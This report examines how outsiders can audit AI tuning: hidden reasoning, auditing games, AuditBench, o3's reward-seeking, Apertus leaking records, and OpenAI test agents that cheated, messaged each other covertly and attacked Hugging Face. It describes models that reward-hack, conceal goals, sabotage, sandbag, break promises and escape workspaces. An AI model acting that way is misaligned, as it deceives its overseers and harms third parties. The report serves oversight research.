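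Anthropic also screens requests before or while the model answers. *Refusals and fallback* lists the kinds of request that the company's classifiers (separate programs that sort text into categories) can decline. One category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Another covers requests that could help someone develop competing AI models, though Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. Anthropic charges customers for a refusal in either category even if the model has produced nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge also applies to honest researchers whose requests are misclassified. Customers can still ask Claude for a short explanation of an answer or the evidence behind it.

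Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may be enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but someone inspecting a model's tuning might need the half-sentence about staying supportive, which a good summariser could reasonably drop. Kambhampati draws a comparison with a teacher who may solve a new problem with many false starts and then present a clean solution to the class. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* noted in 2025 that outsiders had no tools for checking a summary against the original, and they can hardly do so while the original stays hidden.

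### What output probabilities reveal

Before a model writes each word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. An interface can return some of these probabilities along with the text. They contain much more information than the text, which shows only the words the model chose.

In the business plan example from the first section, light training raised the rate of praise from 20 to 27 per cent. Someone who could only read answers would need several hundred from each version of the model to be fairly sure of that change. If we assume for simplicity that the first word of an answer settles whether the model praises the plan, someone who could see the model's probabilities for that word could measure the change with one request to each version.

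They could also estimate how hard the training had pushed. The rule that Shapira and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning can be rearranged as

ln(odds of praise after training) − ln(odds of praise before) = β · (r(praise) − r(criticism))

where r is again the reward and β the strength of the training. If praise went from 20 to 65 per cent, the left-hand side comes to about 2.0. A preference for praise as slight as the annotators' (a reward gap of 0.41) would give this result if β were 5, and so would a gap of 2.0 with a β of 1. The probabilities alone can't separate the two. The equation also holds only in the ideal case, and it requires access to the model from before this stage of training, which companies that keep their weights private have little reason to offer.

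A rival could use the probabilities too. A smaller model learns more from its teacher's 65 per cent probability of giving praise than from a single answer that contains praise. A developer can guard against this by returning the probabilities of only a few likely words, or none at all. Competition is only a conjectured reason for such restrictions. The three companies' guides to their reasoning models contain no such explanation, and a company might also leave the probabilities out because few customers want them.

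### The specification that Claude recited

Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that had shaped it, which is the clearest case of a model revealing such text. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Weiss first noticed the model producing fragments of a "soul_overview". The full text gave detailed instructions about Claude's character, its ethics and how it should think of itself.

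Recited text is hard to interpret without help from the developer. Language models can invent convincing documents, and Weiss could not prove from the output alone that this one was real. The text was not in Claude's system prompt, which suggested that the model had learned it in training, but only Anthropic could confirm this. After it did, outsiders knew what character Anthropic was aiming for and that it had trained Claude on a written description of it. They still did not know which examples and rewards Anthropic used alongside the text, or how closely Claude's behaviour followed it.

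OpenAI responded to questions about o1's reasoning with warnings, whereas Anthropic later published Claude's full constitution, in January 2026. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5. The constitution's licence in effect puts it in the public domain, so a competitor may copy it word for word and train a model on it.

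It would be odd for a company to give rivals that permission if it considered the text a valuable trade secret. Anthropic had not published the document before Weiss found it, but it may simply not have finished it, so this alone is not evidence of a competitive motive. It is also unclear whether the leak led Anthropic to publish the document sooner.

The two companies were also protecting different things. A rival can gain some of a model's abilities by training on its chain of thought, but a specification doesn't contain those abilities. Anthropic now guards Claude's reasoning at least as closely as OpenAI guards its own models' reasoning. Anthropic's choices roughly match the line Toner drew for the Senate between public training goals and private training methods.

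### The reward signal behind the goblins

Some traces of tuning are verbal habits. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward signal.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. This did not worry OpenAI much until GPT-5.4, when the words became more common again and staff found that they were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could then choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

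The system prompt for this personality called for playful language, which could have explained the habit on its own. OpenAI's researchers also compared answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning with and without the two words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in them. As training went on, the habit spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where goblins became more common by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it.

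OpenAI then made the problem worse by reusing the model's own writing. Some high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, and the company included text with many goblin references in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its training examples also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog references were legitimate. A habit can outlive the reward that created it, so finding one in a model doesn't prove that the developer rewarded it when tuning that particular model.

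OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that on 28 April Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out the instruction online and guessed that without it the model would mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

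As with GPT-4o's flattery, a developer explained a side effect of its own tuning, but this time it named a specific reward signal. Users could have counted goblins and perhaps guessed that the Nerdy personality was involved, but only OpenAI could compare the reward scores. The company did not disclose the wording of the reward or its weight relative to other rewards. OpenAI suppressed the habit because it was irritating and sometimes out of place, and nothing suggests that the company was worried about competitors. It also published a command that removes the instruction for Codex users who want the goblins back.

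### When is competition the motive?

Almost any restriction on a model hinders rivals, so that effect is poor evidence of why a developer imposed it. A stricter test is whether the developer itself gave competition, or the risk of copying, as a reason for that particular measure. If only outsiders give this reason, it is an inference, and a stronger one if the developer's own explanation doesn't fully explain what it did. If the only evidence is that the measure would hurt rivals, the motive is a conjecture.

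| Measure | Reason the developer gave | Competitive motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning (2024) | Monitoring, user experience, competitive advantage | Stated, among others |
| OpenAI warns users who probe o1 (2024) | Its terms of use and usage policies | Conjecture, though a likely one |
| OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning that changes hands | Distillation | Stated |
| Anthropic ties encrypted reasoning to its original conversation | Distillation, including the loss of safeguards in copied models | Stated, with a safety argument |
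| Anthropic limits encrypted reasoning to the account that created it | Private information, distillation | Stated, alongside privacy |
| Anthropic declines requests that could help build competing models | Its commercial terms | Stated |
| Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning | Preventing misuse | Inferred from its other measures |
| Google replaces raw reasoning with summaries (2025) | A better product for users of the app | Inferred by others |
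| Companies limit output probabilities | None found in the three guides | Conjecture |
| Anthropic keeps Claude's specification private until 2026 | None known | Conjecture; the free licence counts against it |
| OpenAI suppresses goblins (2026) | Quality of the answers | No evidence of one |

Anthropic's measures against distillation are the hardest to classify. The company's main argument is that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also argues that copying undermines American export controls. Neither argument is about Anthropic's revenue, and both could be sincere. But the measures target people who train other models on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic's commercial terms specifically restrict help with competing models. A fair account can say that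 Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning partly to stop rivals from copying the model, if it also reports why Anthropic considers the copying dangerous.

The case for a competitive motive at Google depends on how well Kilpatrick's explanation holds up. It fits the Gemini app, where hardly anyone read the raw thoughts, but not AI Studio, where Kilpatrick himself said Google had kept them because developers needed them. VentureBeat concluded that hiding them also served as a "competitive moat". By 2026 Google was publicly reporting attempts to extract its models, but that can't establish why it acted in 2025. Kambhampati suggested another possible motive, admittedly as a cynical guess about OpenAI, which is that a company might hide raw reasoning because people would notice how incoherent it is. Kambhampati mentioned that DeepSeek's R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple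 planning problem. Fear of copying seems the most likely reason for the change to AI Studio, but Google has not said so.

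## How much can an outsider work out from the model alone?

People found the goblins and the fragments of Claude's specification more or less by accident. An inspector would want to search deliberately, but a model can answer thousands of questions before it shows a habit it picked up in tuning.

Suppose a habit appears in one of every 100,000 answers to random queries. If p is the chance that it appears in any one answer, the chance of missing it in one answer is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it in all of n answers is (1 − p)^n. The inspector therefore sees it at least once with probability

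1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 per cent chance of success, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a habit shows up in one of every 100,000 queries on average, an outsider would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 1 per cent chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, users would run into this habit about 10,000 times daily.

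A targeted search can do much better because some queries are far more likely than others to bring out a behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that the risk is often concentrated in a few queries. Suppose a model praises hopeless business plans only when users mention that they have already quit their jobs, and does so half the time. If one query in 50,000 fits that description, the praise appears in one query in 100,000 overall. But an inspector who thinks to test that situation has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it within five queries.

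The researchers also used this pattern to forecast behaviour that a small test had missed. They estimated the chance that each query would produce a given behaviour, took the ten highest estimates and extrapolated to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk in 90,000 queries from 900, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An inspector can use this method only for a behaviour they already have in mind. Most of the experiments also relied on output probabilities, which commercial interfaces often restrict.

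Inspectors can also automate the search for revealing queries. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large search that found prompts making the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code. The researchers' own test prompts had shown no sign of this.

### Planting a secret for auditors to find

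Nobody outside a company knows everything that tuning has put into a commercial model, so outsiders can't easily tell how much an inspector has missed. Researchers avoid this problem by training a secret into a model themselves and asking auditors to find it.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means raising its score in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data separated the successful teams from the fourth, which had only an API.

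That result supports giving inspectors more access, but it comes from a single losing team. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so we can't tell from the game which of them it needed. The winners had the training data, which is part of the tuning record, so they weren't working from the model alone.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later set AI agents the same puzzle. A single agent with tools to chat to the model, search data and read the model's internals solved it 13 per cent of the time, and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

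In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on simpler secrets. They trained one model to give hints about a word it would never say. A second followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as a jumble of characters, but would not reveal those instructions. A third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing. A separate, smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

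The most successful method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both methods uncovered the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Almost every method failed to uncover the secret word, although combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language helped.

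Tools that read the model's activations also helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without the secret becoming active inside it, which leaves these tools nothing to detect. Cywiński and colleagues call prefilling a black-box method because it doesn't require the weights, but it does need an interface that accepts half-finished messages, which a company can decline to offer.

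### What AuditBench found

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each attempt.

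| What the agent could use | How often it named the right behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, text completion or writing the user's turn | About 35% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
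| Chat and writing the user's turn, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools didn't need access to the model's weights, and some that did made the agent perform worse. The honesty tool, for instance, often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five weight-based tools together raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

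Weights may be more useful than they appeared in this test, which measured only what one agent managed to do with particular tools. The agent often used them badly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools have also improved since. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty tool that raised the discovery rate on the document-trained models to between 83 and 91 per cent, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. This brings the weight-based approach roughly level with the best black-box one, text completion with a second model's help, which had scored 83 and 87 per cent on the same kinds of model.

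How the researchers had trained a model affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. The models that were hardest to investigate had learned from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Success rates on these models averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, because a flattering model does it in ordinary conversation. It had far more trouble with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Each of those replies would look harmless on its own, so an inspector who saw one might not notice anything wrong.

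### It helps to know what to look for

Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the secret was the user's gender, so it had only two answers to choose from. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried to find the same kind of secret without a hint. They sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to a model trained to assume its user was a woman and to the version without that training. Automated methods for finding patterns in the differences showed that the retrained model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but did not reveal the assumption about gender. Only a few of the prompts could have brought it out, and even those rarely did.

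Kempf and colleagues had more success comparing two versions of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 per cent in the stable version to 13.9 per cent in a preview of its successor, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Google had not documented either change. An outsider can discover that a new version behaves differently if the difference shows up often enough, but can't tell from this what Google changed in its tuning.

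An automated audit can collect evidence of a problem and still miss it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with these models, but its summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had clearly committed sabotage in individual conversations, but those examples were lost among thousands of milder oddities. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. This task was easier than most because the researcher knew to look for sabotage and the models had not learned to conceal it.

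An inspector may suspect a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Kane and colleagues propose training the model a little on blatant examples of the behaviour, while letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some narrow situation tends to pick it up quickly, while a model without it needs more training or more trainable parameters.

One test of this method used the Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When training could change only 5 per cent of the parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of the level of false claims that unrestricted training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the large prompt search had found in this model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were trained from, even when the training examples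 were only related to the hidden behaviour.

Outsiders could in principle do this without seeing the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune models through an interface. The companies would have to adapt those services so that fine-tuning changes only some parameters. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with its alternatives in a realistic audit.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

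An inspector with copies of a model from before and after tuning may not have to guess how it was tuned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both copies on 10,000 samples of random web text unrelated to the tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the differences across the samples.

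They then interpreted this average difference in two ways. First, they translated it into the words it most resembled. Second, they added an enlarged version of it to the tuned model's activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering, which exaggerated whatever the tuning had changed. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a recipe. The top words for another model, which had learned a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers, included "cat" and "kitty".

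An AI agent with this evidence identified the broad subject of the tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat to both copies managed 39 per cent, despite having ten times as many exchanges. The first agent got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

The comparison works well because the tuning was narrow. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by keeping the concept of cakes slightly active all the time, even when it reads unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated document for every ten about the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent could, on average, do more than name the broad subject. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

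Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their AuditBench models may be easier to audit than models whose unwanted behavior emerges from broad tuning. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early draft of their study, where tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. They retrained that model and the gender model with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material, and the advantage disappeared.

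Models with planted behaviours may be unusually hard to inspect in another respect, because researchers train many of them to deny the behaviour. A developer whose model flatters people by accident has no reason to train it to deny doing so. The success rates in these experiments could therefore be higher or lower than inspectors would achieve on a commercial model, depending on the behaviour.

A comparison can also use output probabilities instead of activations. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave one model a hidden preference for owls and another a preference for Fanta. Each model showed its preference when asked about animals or drinks but almost never elsewhere. The researchers attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained the component to imitate the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component was too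 small to copy every difference between the models, so it mainly learned the most consistent one and exaggerated the hidden preference.

Petri then found the planted preference for owls in 70 per cent of its sessions, up from 37 per cent, and the one for Fanta in all of them, up from 33 per cent. Larger components could copy the suspect model more faithfully, but they helped much less. Talaei and colleagues think the method benefited because the component resembled the way they had planted the preferences, so it may do less well on biases from other sources. The method also requires the original model.

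### Do larger models keep secrets better?

A model's writing on one subject might reveal that it is concealing information about another. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained some models to conceal information about subjects such as athletes or wars, and prompted others to do the same. They then had the models write short stories on unrelated themes and trained a classifier to tell the concealing models from honest ones.

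In smaller models, the classifier detected trained concealment with 98 per cent accuracy and prompted concealment with 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Prompted concealment became harder to detect as models grew. For models with 70 billion or more parameters, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance.

This is a problem for an outsider who wants to know whether a hidden system prompt instructs a large model to withhold information. But trained concealment remained easy to detect at every size the researchers tested, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that large models are better at concealing what tuning taught them. Detecting trained concealment may not be as easy in commercial models. The training had made the tested models less fluent and more repetitive, which gave the classifier an obvious signal, and a company would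 probably fix such damage before release.

Having the weights doesn't guarantee that an inspector can identify a model built to deceive. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained some of five models to underperform on tests. The auditors could examine the models' internals, but they classified only one of the five correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. The other team had given the harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious, so this was a harsher test than most inspectors would face.

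### How much access, data and computing power does an audit need?

Inspectors and companies mostly argue about access to the model, but an inspector could also ask for more queries or more computing power. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, queries and computing power can substitute for one another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it learned from, and the size of the probe.

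The first audit estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap between the groups is a property of the classifier's answers.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input. A probe given only the answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries or parameters it had. It did better when given more of the internals, because a full set of matching activations is harder to fake than an answer. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, but the result still illustrates that anyone who tests a model through its developer's interface has to trust that the answers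 come from that model.

The third audit used probes to look for lies by four large language models with public weights. A probe scores 0.5 if it is guessing and 1 if it ranks every lie above every honest reply. With 3,000 sample conversations and no access to the models' internals, probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92, so seeing that layer helped more than having thirty times as much data. With 3,000 conversations and that layer, they scored 0.98. Access to more layers improved the score by almost nothing.

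These scores apply to the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where someone had instructed the model to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. More data sometimes lowered the scores, probably because the probe became too specialised.

How much access an inspector needs depends on what they want to know. Measuring how often a model flatters people mostly takes more queries. The case for examining the model's internals is much stronger when an inspector suspects that it conceals what it knows, though even that access may not be enough to detect an unfamiliar kind of deception.

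### What this means for a commercial model

When a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights and earlier checkpoints private, an outsider cannot use some of these methods and needs the company's cooperation to use others.

| Method | What it requires | Can an outsider use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending many queries, or searching for revealing ones | Ordinary access and money | Yes, within the terms of service |
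| Comparing two released versions | Both versions, or saved answers from the older one | Yes, while both are available |
| Prefilling or writing the user's turn | An interface that accepts unfinished messages | If the company allows it |
| Light extra training | A suitable fine-tuning service | If the company provides one |
| Reading or adjusting activations | The weights | No |
| Comparing the model with its untuned version | The earlier checkpoint, plus activations or full output probabilities | No |

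With what remains, an outsider can show that a model has a habit, but a search that finds nothing proves little, as Casper and colleagues warned. AuditBench gives a rough idea of how little. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have some hidden behaviour, and investigates by chat alone. AuditBench's agent missed the behaviour 64.5 per cent of the time. If we assume that the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the behaviour is there after a clean result is

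(0.5 × 0.645) / (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5) ≈ 0.39

The audit has lowered the inspector's estimate from 50 per cent to 39. With AuditBench's best tool, it would fall to 30 per cent.

Finding out why a model has a habit is harder still. The auditors in these experiments had to name a behaviour, a secret or the subject of some training data, but they did not have to trace a habit such as flattery to the part of the tuning that caused it. Minder and colleagues' comparison comes closest to identifying a cause, but it requires the earlier checkpoint and works poorly on broad tuning.

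An outsider who had saved GPT-4o's earlier answers could have measured how much more it flattered people after the April 2025 update, but could not have discovered by querying the model that its training had used a new reward signal.

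## What does the tuning record show that tests of the finished model miss?

Users noticed when GPT-4o began to flatter people in April 2025, but they learned the cause only because OpenAI told them. The company's early view was that several changes, including a new reward signal, had each looked beneficial alone but did harm together.

The rule from the first section shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose a model praises bad business plans 20 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, the main reward scores criticism 0.5 higher than praise, and β is 5. Training then cuts the rate of praise to 2 per cent. The developer considers two changes, each of which adds 0.3 to the score for praise. With either change alone, criticism still scores higher and training cuts the rate to 8 per cent. With both, praise scores 0.1 higher than criticism and training raises the rate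 to 29 per cent. A developer who tested the changes one at a time could reasonably approve both.

These numbers are invented, but in real cases, too, many combinations of rewards could produce the same rate of praise. The developer can look up how each signal scored the answers, or retrain the model with one change removed. Nobody outside OpenAI could do either with GPT-4o, so the public had to rely on the company's account.

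Outsiders have since seen more of the record in a few cases, including checkpoints from the training of a commercial model.

### How o3 came to side with its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the model behaves the same way in both cases.

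Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measured it in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. All four came from one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

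The researchers first changed what the model believed about its grader by training copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both then took a coding test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

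| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

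A later checkpoint might simply be better at absorbing invented documents. To check this, the researchers also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and tested conflicts between four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while the results of conflicts between the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise test, but smaller and less certain on some others.

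The last checkpoint alone could not have shown this trend. An inspector who found the gap between 87 and 9 per cent would not know whether it came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. Both checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, so a simple count would have suggested little change.

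Ordinary safety tests have a further weakness, because a model that is good at guessing what graders want may also guess which behavior will pass the safety test. That is partly why the researchers used training to change the model's beliefs instead of stating the grader's preference in a prompt. They publish a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats such a prompt as a test and writes its code the way the user prefers.

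The study also required unusual access. The team trained 36 versions of each checkpoint for the quotation marks and similar preferences alone. Because the run left out safety training, the results are stronger evidence about what reinforcement learning can do to a model than about the o3 that OpenAI's customers used.

### What fully open models add

Anyone can study the training stages of a fully open model, because its developers publish much of its training record as well as its weights. Two such model families are Apertus, from Switzerland, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Both come with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

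For version 1.5, the Apertus team released a checkpoint for each stage of tuning and described the data. Supervised fine-tuning used 3.7 million text conversations, along with images and audio, and included about 16,000 examples of safety refusals. Reinforcement learning used 349,300 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code and law, none of them about safety. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trained the model on preferences without a separate reward model and aimed at truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions.

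*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether Apertus could keep personal records confidential. The model played an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital. Its system prompt contained the records of three invented people and a rule to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. The user, logged in as one of the three, gave a wrong social security number or diagnosis for someone else and asked the model to correct it.

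The version with 8 billion parameters disclosed the record in 71 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 82 per cent after reinforcement learning and 97 per cent after preference tuning. It therefore leaked most of the time from the first stage, and the next two made it worse. Someone who tested only the released model, which leaked in 96 per cent of cases, might blame a single stage.

The published data suggests a possible reason for the leaks. In about 90 per cent of the replies that leaked a record, the model corrected a wrong value the user had given. Training that rewards correct and truthful answers could well strengthen that tendency, particularly if it includes no examples where the right response is to leave an error uncorrected. This is a hypothesis, but with open data a research team could test it by removing some of the training examples, tuning the model again and checking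 whether it leaks less.

Comparing checkpoints can also rule out a suspected cause. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model exposed protected information in 88 per cent of complete replies when it reasoned before answering. The rate was 87 to 91 per cent after each later stage, so reinforcement learning and preference tuning did not introduce the problem.

The stages also affect different kinds of leak differently. In the 70-billion-parameter version, preference tuning cut disclosure in response to direct requests from 32 to 4 per cent, but the model still leaked in response to 95 per cent of requests for a correction. A developer who tested only direct requests would have thought tuning had nearly solved the problem.

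These percentages don't carry over to commercial models, or even to other open ones. The same requests for a correction succeeded 87 per cent of the time with Qwen3 8B, 10 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B and 0 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. Open projects are also a poor guide to the effects of human annotators because, as Lambert points out, none of them has published both its human preference data and the methods behind it. But the Apertus results show that a tuning stage meant to improve a model can make it less safe in a specific way. The method for finding that stage would work on any model whose developer has kept its checkpoints.

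### A faulty training task can leave few signs

Models practise in environments, which are simulated tasks with scored results. If the scoring has a loophole, a model can learn to exploit it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, a review at Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of environments for faults such as loopholes, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

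Anthropic's researchers then deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulations, this model was more willing than Anthropic's production models to break out of its isolated workspace, attack infrastructure and get round safety controls, yet it could look largely normal on broad safety tests. An inspector with access to the environments might have found the loopholes without guessing which situation would bring out the bad behaviour. However, the experiment used a high concentration of faulty tasks, and Anthropic cautioned that such loopholes were not a confirmed cause of the incidents in which its own agents had reached live systems.

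Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders routinely test checkpoints, inspect training data and environments, and review the decisions a developer made during tuning. Its main concern is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might reveal this partway through training but learn to hide it by the end. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

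Its argument for reviewing decisions is persuasive even for less sinister models. Suppose a developer finds alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and trains it on examples with nicer reasoning. Some weeks later the passages return, and the developer does it again. Each response is sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has more or less trained the model to write reasoning that looks good. Clean reasoning in the finished model is then weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

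An inspector who had all the training data might still not realise how often the developer had adjusted the model's training in response to what it saw, or why it had added each dataset. The inspector would learn both from a log of what the developer saw and how it responded. Apollo thinks developers could share such a log more easily than their data, because the log reveals less that a competitor could use. Apollo also concedes that nobody yet knows how many rounds of adjustment are too many.

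### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The fullest outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave one another messages in an internal software repository, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that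 the investigators call HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

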